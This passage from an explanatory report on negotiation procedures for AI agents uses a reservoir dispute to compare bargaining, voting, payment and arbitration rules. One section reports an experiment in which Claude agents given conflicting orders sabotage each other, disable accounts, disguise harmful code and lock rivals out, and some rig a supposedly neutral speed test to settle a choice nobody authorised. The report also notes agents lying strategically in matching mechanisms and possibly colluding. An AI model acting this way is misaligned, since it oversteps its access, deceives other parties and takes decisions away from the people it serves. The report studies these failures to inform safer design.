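*x* = (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

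Suppose the city and the farmers are dividing some spare water. The city has other sources and can wait, so its patience is 0.9. The farmers' crops are drying out, so theirs is 0.8. If the city's agent moves first, the city gets 0.2/0.28, or about 71% of the water, and the farmers get 29%. The farmers' share would rise to 36% if their agent moved first, and to 47% if it moved second but they were as patient as the city. Patience matters more here than moving first, and the farmers' greater need reduces their share because it makes them less able to wait.

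The derivation assumed that each party always asks for the same share. Avner Shaked and John Sutton later found a short proof that no other result is possible if the parties never make threats they would not carry out. Let *m* be the smallest share party 1 could end up with when it moves first, and *M* the largest share party 2 could end up with when party 2 moves first. Party 2 will accept anything above *d*₂*M*, so *m* is at least 1 − *d*₂*M*. Party 1 can refuse party 2's offer and secure *d*₁*m*, so *M* is at most 1 − *d*₁*m*. Together, these bounds imply that *m* is at least (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂). Exchanging "smallest" and "largest" shows that party 1 cannot get more than that either. The parties agree on the first offer, so they lose nothing to delay.

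The form of the cost strongly affects the split. Rubinstein also considered parties who each lose a fixed amount each period of talks. When party 1 moves first, it takes everything if it loses less per period than party 2. If it loses more, it gets only what party 2 loses in one period. A planner who charges agents a fee per round to speed up talks could therefore give nearly the whole benefit to whichever client finds the fee slightly easier to bear.

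*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects this procedure to the Nash product. It compares two reasons to settle: impatience and the risk that talks will break down after a refusal. As either pressure becomes negligible, the result approaches a Nash bargaining solution. With impatience, the more patient party's gain has a larger exponent in the product. In the water example, shrinking the delay between offers removes the advantage of moving first, but the city still gets 68%. With a shared risk of breakdown, the exponents are equal, and the split approaches 50:50 if both parties value water in proportion to its volume.

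If the authority doesn't want to reward patience, it could have the agents exchange offers in seconds, so that delay need not harm anyone much, and announce a small chance that each refusal will end the talks. The farmers' drying crops would then affect the outcome less. The drawbacks are that some talks may end by bad luck and that a party that fears failure more will do worse, as it does under Nash's rule in general.

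These predictions cover only two parties who know each other's preferences and can divide the benefit finely. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show that if two parties divide a dollar in whole cents and both have a patience above 0.99, any division can result. This case may be normal for agents that reply in seconds, since they lose almost nothing by waiting another round and money still comes in cents, though Binmore and colleagues considered it unusual.

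When three parties take turns, any division can result if their patience is at least 0.5. The reservoir has three parties and only four plans, so the theory does not predict which plan they would choose. Busch and Wen (1995) show in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* that several results are also possible when the parties' actions during the talks affect what they receive in the meantime. This applies to farmers who can pump groundwater while they negotiate.

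### Concessions in small steps

Another procedure has both sides start with their favourite plans and move towards each other. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, sets out the version for two agents:

1. Both agents propose a plan at the same time.
2. If one agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, they adopt that proposal. If this is true of both, they toss a coin.
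3. Otherwise, each agent either makes a new proposal that is better for the other side or repeats its old one.
4. If both repeat their proposals, the talks fail.

The protocol does not specify who should give way. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested in 1930 that it should be the agent with more to lose from failure. For agent *i*, with gains measured over the fallback, his formula is

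*Z*ᵢ = (gain from its own proposal − gain from the other's proposal)/gain from its own proposal

*Z*ᵢ is the highest risk of failure that agent *i* would accept for a chance of getting its own proposal. The agent with the lower *Z*ᵢ concedes enough that the other must concede next.

In a negotiation without the farmers, the city's agent proposes A and the conservation body's agent proposes C. If the city gave in, it would lose 40 of its 70 points of gain, so its *Z* is 0.57. The conservation body would lose 28 of its 38 points, so its *Z* is 0.74. With the lower *Z*, the city concedes and proposes B. By giving in now, the city would lose 15 of 45 points (0.33) and the conservation body 8 of 38 (0.21), so the conservation body concedes and they settle on B.

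B also has the largest product of the two gains, which follows from the rule for who gives way. *Z*₁ is at most *Z*₂ exactly when agent 1's proposal has a product of gains no larger than agent 2's. In every round, the agent whose proposal has the lower product gives way, until they reach the highest product available.

Agents may not want to follow the rule to the end. If both have the same *Z* one step before agreement, the rule requires both to concede, but either would do better by not conceding if the other does. If neither concedes, they get nothing. The agents can protect themselves by choosing at random whether to concede, but then some talks fail. Endriss describes a simpler alternative, in which every agent submits one plan and the planner adopts the one with the highest product. No agent can do better than to submit a plan with the highest possible product, however many agents there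 are. However, the planner has to know everyone's utilities, so it could calculate the answer without the agents.

Concession becomes hard to define with three parties. When the city's agent moves from A to B, the conservation body gains 20 points and the farmers lose 10. Endriss lists seven possible definitions. If a concession must be better for both other parties, the city's agent can move from A only to D, its client's worst plan. If it need only be better for one of them, the agent can switch between A and B forever, because A is better for the farmers and B is better for the conservation body. If it must raise the sum, the minimum or the product of the other parties' utilities, the move to B counts, and the talks are certain to end because each agent can make only a limited number of such moves. The planner builds a welfare function into the protocol by picking one of these definitions.

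### One text that everybody edits

A mediator can write one draft, collect objections and revise it until everyone accepts, so the parties don't have to trade offers. American mediators worked this way at Camp David in 1978, and Roger Fisher and William Ury popularized the method in *Getting to Yes* (1981). *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) gives language-model agents a similar process. The parties state their positions, the mediator identifies the points in dispute and proposes a solution with its legal basis, and the parties accept it, reject it or suggest changes. The talks stop at agreement, at a confirmed disagreement or after a fixed number of rounds. The mediator then writes a final solution.

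This procedure needs less information than the others, since the mediator only has to learn whether each party accepts the draft and what it would change. Any party can refuse, so none has to accept less than its fallback. But the mediator strongly influences which agreement the parties reach. Suppose the first draft is worth 60 to the city, 55 to the farmers and 15 to the river, and both A and B would be better for all three. Once the mediator revises the draft into either one, the parties will not switch to the other, because the city would refuse to move from A to B and the river would refuse to move from B to A.

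The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It worked with groups of up to five people on questions such as whether to lower the voting age:

1. Each person writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
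3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the best drafts.
5. The people rank these drafts and criticise the winner.
6. The models write and rank new drafts using the criticism, and the people vote again.

The 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The lead was modest, but the AI took seconds and the human mediators several minutes. Participants found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, and groups were less divided after the discussions it mediated.

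Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), looking back at the design in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, write that most of the quality came from the simulated election in steps 3 and 4, not from the drafting. They prefer rankings to adding up scores because people could exaggerate their scores to gain influence. Before the criticism, the statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. After it, the minority had more influence than its share of the group, which a planner could consider a fault or a useful protection.

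The predictions in step 3 can also be unfair. If a model predicts some people's rankings less accurately, for example because they write in non-standard English, the votes it casts for them will be worse. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. For a group of 1,000, they propose starting with 100 tables of ten people, then combining the tables into clusters of ten, and finally seeking one agreement among the clusters, so that people can inspect the text at each stage. They have not shown that this works.

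Others question whether consensus should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards agreement. A related worry is that a mediator can change people's opinions by rewriting what they say. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models an AI system that alters the opinions people exchange, and examines how the direction of its bias affects the group's eventual opinions.

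The Habermas Machine mediated between people, while *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) lets agents take their places. On this public platform, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, joins discussions on its own, writes possible group statements and ranks those written by others. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from these rankings.

Low and colleagues compared the platform's method with nine others on ten discussions. Two language models judged whether each statement represented the users better than a standard one-step summary did, and rated how actionable the statement was from 1 to 5.

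| Method | Beats the standard summary (judge 1, judge 2) | Actionable, out of 5 (judge 1, judge 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model, instructed to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a group text cannot be both fully representative and fully actionable. The size of the trade-off is unclear, because one judge rated the specific statement as representing users badly and the other rated it nearly as representative as the platform's statement. In a water dispute, everybody could accept "we will share the reservoir responsibly", but nobody would know how much water to release. To prevent this, the authority could require every draft to state volumes and dates.

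An agent's acceptance is also weaker evidence than its client's. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others were probably satisfied, but users who never looked at the opinions would also have left them unchanged. For a binding agreement, the planner should ask each client to approve the final text.

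### Voting and the order of the votes

If unanimous acceptance takes too long, the authority could let the majority decide. Voting needs only rankings of the options, so nobody has to assign a numerical value to a healthy river.

Majorities prefer A to C, C to D and D to A. If the parties vote on two plans at a time, with the winner facing the next plan, the order of the votes decides the result.

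| Order | Result if all vote honestly | Result if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| C against D, then the winner against A | A | D |
| A against D, then the winner against C | C | A |
| A against C, then the winner against D | D | C |

In the last column, the agents know one another's rankings and vote with the final round in mind. In the first row, C would lose to A in the final, but D would beat A. The conservation body's agent therefore votes for D to stop A from winning, even though C is its client's favourite. The person who sets the order can still choose the result, but needs to know whether the agents will look ahead.

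An authority that wants plan B can get honest voters to choose it by setting the order of the votes between pairs of plans. D beats A in the first vote, C beats D in the second, and B beats C in the third. B would have lost to either A or D.

The Schulze method does not depend on an agenda because it uses all the pairwise results at once. It breaks cycles by giving less weight to narrower majorities. In the reservoir example, every majority is two to one and the cycle A, B, C, D, A includes all four plans, so the result is a four-way tie. The authority would have to publish a tie-breaking rule beforehand, and that rule would determine which plan wins.

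A majority can also approve a plan that leaves the third party below its fallback. The planner can remove such plans before the vote if it knows the fallbacks, but then each party has a reason to overstate its own.

### What happens when parties misreport

If the authority maximizes the sum of reported utilities and everyone reports honestly, it picks plan A, which gives the conservation body 20 points. If the conservation body triples all its reported utilities, the authority picks D, just as it would if it counted the river's points three times. The conservation body's true utility rises from 20 to 45, and the city's falls from 90 to 30. If the city and the farmers triple their reports too, the choice returns to A, so the parties can all exaggerate just to offset each other's exaggeration.

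A scale-invariant rule prevents this trick, but not lies about how the plans compare. Under the Nash product, the authority picks B, which is worth 40 to the conservation body. If the conservation body says A is worth 19 instead of 20, and B 28 instead of 40, the products for A, B and C become 31,500, 32,400 and 34,200. The authority then picks C, which is worth 48 to the conservation body.

Asking for rankings instead of numbers does not solve the problem either. Suppose each party's first choice gets three points, its second two, its third one and its last none. With honest rankings, A and D tie at five points, and a coin toss between them gives the conservation body an average of 32.5. If the body falsely ranks D above C, D wins outright and the body gets 45.

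The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved separately by Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, shows that under any procedure that selects one outcome from the parties' rankings, a party can sometimes gain by lying about its ranking, unless one party always gets its favourite among the outcomes that can win. The theorem assumes that at least three outcomes can win and that the parties may rank them in any order.

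The theorem does not imply that every vote offers such an opportunity or that agents will find it. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) identifies the opportunities by trying every ballot one voter could cast while keeping the other voters' ballots the same. The authority could do this too, since four plans allow only 24 strict rankings per party.

Language-model agents sometimes find profitable lies. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that when agents lied under the Boston mechanism, which tries to satisfy everyone's first choices first, they often got a partner they liked at least as much as they would have by telling the truth. Under EADA, a more complicated procedure, their lies often hurt them. A complicated procedure may not discourage lying once agents are good enough to work it out, and honest clients would also find it harder to understand.

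A strategy-proof rule is still possible when the theorem's conditions don't hold. With only two plans, a majority vote is strategy-proof, because voting for the plan you like less can only help it win. With more plans, the authority could draw one party at random and adopt that party's favourite. Nobody gains by lying, but B never wins, and on average the city and the conservation body get less than B would give them.

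A procedure can also remove the incentive to lie when the dispute is about a single quantity and each party prefers results closer to its own ideal. Suppose the city wants to release 10 million cubic metres in June, the farmers 20 million and the conservation body 60 million. The average is 30 million, but the conservation body can raise it to 50 million by asking for 120 million. The median is 20 million, and the conservation body can't raise it by asking for more. Asking for less than 20 million would lower the median, moving it further from what the conservation body wants.

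*The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) likewise advises against averaging when the parties care about the outcome and can misrepresent their preferences. The median, however, ignores how badly the river needs the water. It also cannot settle the choice among the four plans, because they do not fit on one such scale, as the cycle in the majorities shows.

### Payments that reward the truth

If the parties can pay money, the planner can use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973:

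1. Each party reports what every plan is worth to it in money.
2. The planner picks the plan with the highest total.
3. Each party pays for the loss it causes the others, meaning the highest total they could have had without it minus their total under the chosen plan.

If the reservoir utilities are in millions of dollars, plan A wins with a total of 180. Without the city, the other two would have chosen D, which is worth 130 to them. A is worth only 90 to them, so the city pays the difference of 40. A would still have been chosen without the farmers or the conservation body, so they pay nothing. After the payment, the city is left with 50, the farmers with 70 and the conservation body with 20.

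The payment rule gives each party a reason to report truthfully. A party ends up with its own value for the chosen plan plus the others' reported values, minus an amount that its own report cannot change. It therefore wants the planner to choose the plan that maximises its true value plus the others' reported values, which the planner does if the party reports truthfully. If the conservation body triples its report, it again gets D, worth 45 to it. But the city and the farmers could have had 160 without it and get only 115 under D, so it pays the difference of 45 and ends up with nothing, instead of the 20 it would get by reporting truthfully.

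VCG makes honesty each party's best choice and selects the plan with the highest total, but it does not help the worst-off. Like the plain sum, it can leave a party below its fallback without compensation. Comparing values in money also favours parties that can pay more.

Paying the city's 40 to the conservation body would give that body a reason to lie. By reporting 64 for D instead of 45, it could raise the city's payment to 59 while A still won by 180 to 179. The money has to go to somebody whose reports do not affect the amount, such as the authority. To compensate the conservation body, the authority could promise it a fixed grant before anyone reports. A grant of 25 would bring it to 45 under plan A without giving it a reason to lie.

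VCG is also vulnerable to parties who coordinate their lies. If the farmers and the conservation body each add 50 to their reports for D, its total rises to 260 and it wins. D would still win if either of them left, so neither pays anything. The farmers get 85 instead of 70, and the conservation body gets 45 instead of 20. Agents that can message one another might arrange this, much as the vending-machine agents formed cartels.

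Albayaydh and Zhao caution that guarantees of honesty hold only in restricted settings like this one, where there is money and the parties value it in a simple way. Their auction results leave open whether language models report honestly when those guarantees hold.

### Private values and voluntary trade

VCG can also require outside money when one party sells something to another. Suppose a farmer owns water worth 40 to her and 70 to the city. The city pays 40, the value the farmer gives up. To make the farmer report honestly as well, VCG has to pay her 70, the water's value to the city, so someone else must supply the remaining 30.

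Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no other procedure escapes this problem. Suppose the buyer and the seller each know only their own value, and neither can be sure that the buyer's is higher. Then no procedure can have all of these properties:

- the water changes hands whenever the city values it more;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
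- no outsider contributes money;
- each side does best by acting on its true value when the other does too.

This theorem, unlike the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, applies even when the parties can pay each other. It also covers bargaining in which nobody formally reports a value, because any such bargaining produces the same results as some procedure with honest reports. A planner who insists on voluntary trade without a subsidy must therefore accept that some useful deals will fail.

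The loss may be tolerable. Suppose the city's and the farmer's values for the water are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the water always went to whoever valued it more, the average benefit from trade would be 16.7. The best voluntary procedure without a subsidy achieves 14.1, or 84% of that, by allowing the sale only when the city's value is at least 25 higher than the farmer's. The authority could also fix the price at 50 and let each side accept or refuse. This achieves 75% of the maximum benefit, and neither side can gain by lying. For a public body, a rule that is easy to explain may well be worth losing the other 9 percentage points.

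The planner can also change the conditions so that the theorem no longer applies, for example by learning the parties' values from meter readings and crop prices. The initial division of ownership matters too. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who start with roughly equal shares can voluntarily transfer the whole asset to whoever values it most, without a subsidy, if their private values come from the same range of possibilities. The authority might therefore find it easier to divide new water rights evenly and let the parties trade than to give them all to one side.

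### Matching procedures to announced values

The table uses the announcements from the earlier comparison of welfare functions and also shows whether honesty is always a party's best choice. The entries assume that agents follow the theory.

| Procedure | Nobody below the fallback | Wastes nothing | Equal standing | Worst-off first | Scale invariance | Honesty always best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
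| Alternating offers, two parties | Yes | Yes, if the benefit divides finely | Only with equal patience and very short delays | No | Yes | No, seeming patient helps |
| Monotonic concession with Zeuthen's rule, two parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| One text, revised until all accept | Yes | Only if the mediator finds every improvement | Depends on the mediator | Depends on the mediator | Yes | No |
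| Majority votes on pairs of plans | No | Not always | Yes, apart from whoever sets the order | No | Yes | No |
| Median of a single quantity | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| VCG payments | No | Picks the highest total, but the payments leave the group | Yes, in money | No | No | Yes, unless parties collude |

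## What happens when the agents cannot agree

The fallback affects the result even when the talks succeed. Suppose a court would order enough river flow after a failure to raise the conservation body's fallback from 10 to 35. As with the rise to 25 considered earlier, plan A drops out, and the Nash products (the gains multiplied together) also change:

| Plan | River's fallback is 10 | River's fallback is 35 |
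|---|---|---|
| A | 35,000 | Below the fallback |
| B | 54,000 | 9,000 |
| C | 34,200 | 11,700 |
| D | 22,750 | 6,500 |

The Nash choice moves from B to C. The conservation body gets 48 points instead of 40, even though the parties agree and the court never issues an order. Leximin on gains and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also move from B to C. Even the sum moves, from A to B, if the planner first removes plans that leave any party below the fallback.

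### Fallbacks that parties improve, invent or threaten

The conservation body therefore has a reason to pay for a lawsuit even if it expects to settle. Under the Nash product, the lawsuit helps only if it raises the fallback above 32, the point at which C's product exceeds B's.

Claiming a fallback of 35 works as well as having one, provided the authority believes the claim. The city can do the same. If it claims a fallback of 50, A beats B by 20,000 to 18,000, and the city receives 90 points instead of 65. But if the city claims 55 and the conservation body claims 45, no plan satisfies both claims, so the talks fail and the parties get their true fallbacks of 20, 20 and 10.

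A party can also gain by worsening another party's fallback, which John Nash analysed in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). If the city credibly threatens to cut off the river's remaining flow should talks fail, and this lowers the conservation body's fallback from 10 to −5, A beats B by 87,500 to 81,000.

The simplest protection is to fix the fallback before the talks, using records nobody can change, such as average releases over the past five years. If the authority can't do that, it should separate the facts from the ratings. A hydrologist can estimate how much water the river would get without an agreement, and the authority can score that amount with the function the client supplied earlier. To check a claim about an outside option, the authority can ask for evidence, such as a signed offer from another water supplier.

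*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) derives the fallback from what the agents plan to do. Each agent submits the action it would take on its own and states whether it wants to delegate to a mediator. The mediator calculates what each agent would get if nobody delegated. It chooses the delegating agents' actions to maximise their total utility without leaving any of them below that fallback. In simulations, this produced more total welfare than no mediator or one that punished agents for staying out. An agent could still submit a hostile action to lower the others' fallbacks, but it would have to carry out that action if the others declined to delegate.

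### Ways to end a deadlock

Any rule for ending a deadlock becomes the new fallback, so the agents will take it into account from the start. The next table shows what the three parties can expect under several rules and which plans would be better for all of them.

| If the talks fail | City, farmers and river expect | Plans better for all three |
|---|---|---|
| The original fallback applies | 20, 20, 10 | A, B, C, D |
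| Plan A is already in force and continues | 90, 70, 20 | None |
| The city has precedence and chooses | 90, 70, 20 | None |
| The authority draws one of the four plans at random | 59, 66, 38 | None |
| A coin decides between the original fallback and that draw | 39, 43, 24 | B, C |

If the status quo continues when the agents cannot agree, any party that prefers it can block a change. Because all four plans are Pareto-efficient, whichever one is in force will stay in force if every party has to approve a change. The planner can restore a reason to negotiate by having the old plan expire on a set date.

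A fixed order of precedence is quick and requires no utility functions, which makes it useful in an emergency. However, the party ranked first has no reason to concede, and the others have nothing to offer it. The authority could limit precedence to particular needs, for example by putting the city first for drinking water and the river first for summer flow. The parties would still have to negotiate over the rest.

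The lottery seems fair, but it removes the reason to agree. The farmers do reasonably well under every plan, so they prefer the lottery, worth 66 to them on average, to the compromise B, worth 60. Adding a 50% chance of no agreement makes B and C attractive to everybody again, but it sometimes leaves everybody with almost nothing.

A deadline doesn't change the fallback, but it gives the agents a reason to wait, since an early concession may prove unnecessary. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) reports that many pairs of people in bargaining experiments agreed only in the final seconds. The agent that makes the last offer before the deadline has the same advantage as the agent that makes the offer in the single-offer protocol. If that is the city's agent, it can wait and then propose A.

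#### Arbitration

In conventional arbitration, an outsider may impose any settlement. Suppose a city and a group of farmers are dividing 100 million cubic metres of spare water. The city demands 80, the farmers offer it 30, and the arbitrator awards it the midpoint, 55. If the city had lowered its demand to 70 during the talks, it would have received 50. Each unit a side concedes reduces its award by half a unit, so both sides do best by demanding everything. Labour economists call this the chilling effect of arbitration. An arbitrator who ignores the offers and judges the case on its merits avoids this problem, but a party that expects to win still has little reason to concede.

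Final-offer arbitration requires the arbitrator to choose one side's last offer without changing it. The economist Carl Stevens proposed it in 1966, and Major League Baseball uses it for salary disputes. A more extreme demand now has a lower chance of winning. Suppose both sides think that the amount the arbitrator considers fair for the city is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60, and that the arbitrator picks the closer offer. If the farmers offer 40 and the city demands *h*, the city's chance of winning is 1 − (*h* − 40)/40. Its expected award above 40 is therefore

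(*h* − 40) × [1 − (*h* − 40)/40]

This is highest at *h* = 60. By the same calculation, the farmers' best reply to 60 is 40. The offers end up 20 apart instead of 100, and a party that dislikes risk would rather settle near 50 than gamble on 40 or 60.

Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill derived the general version in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983). The more uncertain the parties are about the arbitrator, the further apart their offers stay. If the possible range were 30 to 70, the offers would be 40 apart. A language model that both sides can consult beforehand may be more predictable than a human arbitrator. That would probably bring the offers closer together, but both sides could also rehearse ways of flattering the model.

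Endriss's procedure is a form of final-offer arbitration for any number of parties. It adopts the submitted plan with the highest Nash product. If each reservoir agent submits its client's favourite plan, A wins and the conservation body scores 20. The conservation body's agent can raise that score to 40 by submitting B instead.

#### Referral to people

When agents refer a deadlock to a human authority, they face a delay and a decision they may not be able to predict. Both give them some reason to settle first, unless one side expects the authority to favour it. If referral has no downside for them, agents may also refer difficult questions without trying to solve them. The authority can limit this by requiring a joint statement of what the agents have agreed and which questions remain, and by deciding only those questions.

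The rule must also specify what happens while the agents wait for an official to reply. If plan A stays in force during that time, the city gains from every week of delay.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which the agents had no such rules. The company ran three copies of the same Claude model in Claude Code, its programming tool, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held an application's server code, written in Python, which each agent had to rewrite in a different language. None of the agents initially knew about the others. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model. It based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

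The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work, and all the models Anthropic tested assumed this was deliberate. They began to sabotage one another and protect their own changes. They stopped each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out. In other runs, some agents gave up.

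Anthropic counts a run as a truce only if all three agents accept the resolution. By this measure, 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours. According to Hyrax, a website that discusses the experiment, 61% of the Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of the Opus 4.6 runs ended by force.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended, and in many of them the agents used force along the way. Models in the Mythos class often locked the other agents out first and later reversed this. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model does not necessarily coordinate better and can use force sooner. The three agents in each run were also copies of one model, so they may have understood each other more easily than agents from competing companies would.

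In many of the successful runs, the agents eventually realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised in notes left in the code, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. Anthropic doesn't report how often they asked. By that point they had done the damage, so a planner shouldn't count on agents to report a conflict to a human before they start fighting.

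In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead proposed a performance tournament between the three languages. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the code and their users' instructions. This was more peaceful than sabotage, but nobody had authorised the agents to choose the language by a speed test, and the users whose agents lost might have had good reasons for wanting a different one.

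The experiment's planner had left several questions open:

- Whose order takes priority?
- May an agent change another agent's work or access rights?
- What should an agent do when it discovers a conflicting order?
- Which version stays in use until someone decides?

Every agent had enough access to impose its own answer, so they fought when they could not agree. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends an agreed set of tasks and a written description of each agent's role and scope. For this conflict, it would probably have been enough to keep the Python version running, let only one agent at a time change it, and name a person to choose the language. The water authority faces the same problem if it gives all three agents control of the dam's gates.

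### Making failure cheaper without changing who wins

A mild fallback makes a failed negotiation less harmful, but it also weakens the agents' reasons to concede. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a way to avoid this trade-off in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every client at least as well off as before, whatever the agents would otherwise have done. The clients therefore don't need to predict how the negotiation would go.

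In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to have an army. If both demand it with armies, they fight a war. A country without an army risks invasion if the other has one, so by default both representatives choose to have armies.

The countries can instead tell both representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat conflicting unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war. The first number in each pair is Aliceland's.

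| What the representatives do | With armies | Without armies, as instructed | Without armies, true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The second and third columns are identical, so the representatives should demand or refrain exactly as they would have with armies. The country that would have won the desert still wins it. The only difference is that two incompatible demands now lead to a harmless quarrel, worth 1 to each country, instead of a war.

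Suppose each representative demands the desert with probability 1/4. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise this to 1. The size of the gain depends on this probability, but the new instructions could not leave either country worse off.

#### Renegotiation

Agents can also make their usual demands first and replace the result only if the talks fail. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that can read each other's code and do this:

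1. Each program checks whether the other is willing to renegotiate.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their default strategies.
3. If both programs name the same improvement on that result, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

Suppose two assistants are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first client and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own client's favourite, there is no meeting and both clients get 0. With renegotiation, they meet in slot 3 and each client gets 1. Two sides in a war over territory could instead hold a lottery for it, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning the war. The reservoir parties could likewise replace a lawsuit with a lottery, if they agreed on each side's chance of winning in court.

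DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to renegotiate at least up to the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. For the reservoir plans, those payoffs are 30 for the city, 50 for the farmers and 20 for the conservation body. Suppose engineers can design an interim plan with exactly those payoffs. The authority would carry it out if the talks failed, but the agents would negotiate as if failure still meant payoffs of 20, 20 and 10.

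The "as if" is essential because, if the agents treated the interim plan as their real fallback, the city's agent would no longer gain anything by accepting D, nor would the farmers' agent by accepting C or the conservation body's agent by accepting A.

#### What has to hold, and what can go wrong

The instructions must be binding, visible to the other side, and take effect only if the other side gives matching ones. If Aliceland alone leaves its army at home, it loses 5 and Bobbesia gains 5. Representatives must also avoid options that are worse whatever the other side does, and act the same way in situations with the same structure. A language model might instead make bolder demands once clashes no longer do any damage.

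The clients may do that too. Once war is impossible, Aliceland's parliament could appoint a representative who always demands the desert. Aliceland would receive 2 if Bobbesia's representative gave way and 1 if not, so it would never do worse than if it hadn't made the appointment. If the countries still had armies, the same appointment could lead to war. This is an example of moral hazard, in which protection from a loss encourages people to risk it.

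DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two possible safeguards. An agent could make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part, or the same demands it would have made if it had known about that refusal before setting them. An agent that asks for 60% whether or not the other side takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have asked for only 50% had it known the other side would refuse. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which safeguard the other side would require before taking part.

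Letting agents inspect each other also carries a risk. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that it can make aggressive commitments more credible. Two agents might each commit to demanding 60% before seeing that the other has done the same.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, need less access to the agents' instructions. Representatives choose between words that have no effect by themselves, and the clients promise beforehand which real actions will follow from each combination. Their follow-up, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), adds payments to this procedure. In its version of the game of Chicken, each player either dares or swerves:

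| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the promises |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Player 2 has another option, which gives 8 to player 1 and nothing to itself. It would never choose this without compensation, but the players can split the 8 points to produce the payoffs in the last three rows. For the first row, they promise a lottery with a 5/12 chance of the original crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so each player still ranks the outcomes, and any gambles between them, in the same order.

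The players could also sell an outsider a claim on what they would lose if the negotiation failed. In another version of Chicken, every outcome gives the players 6 in total, except −18 if both dare. They promise that if both dare, they will carry out a better outcome and pay the outsider the difference of 24. Each player still ends up with −9, so daring is as risky as before. The outsider pays for this promise in advance, and the players split the money. If the outsider expects each player to dare one time in six, the promise is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The outsider must have no influence over the players' choices, and the players must not learn the price until afterwards, so that it doesn't affect what they expect of each other.

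Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Payments made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable. They also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because there were more ways to divide the benefit. In the reservoir example, each party would want an interim plan close to its own favourite, and the agents could deadlock over that too.

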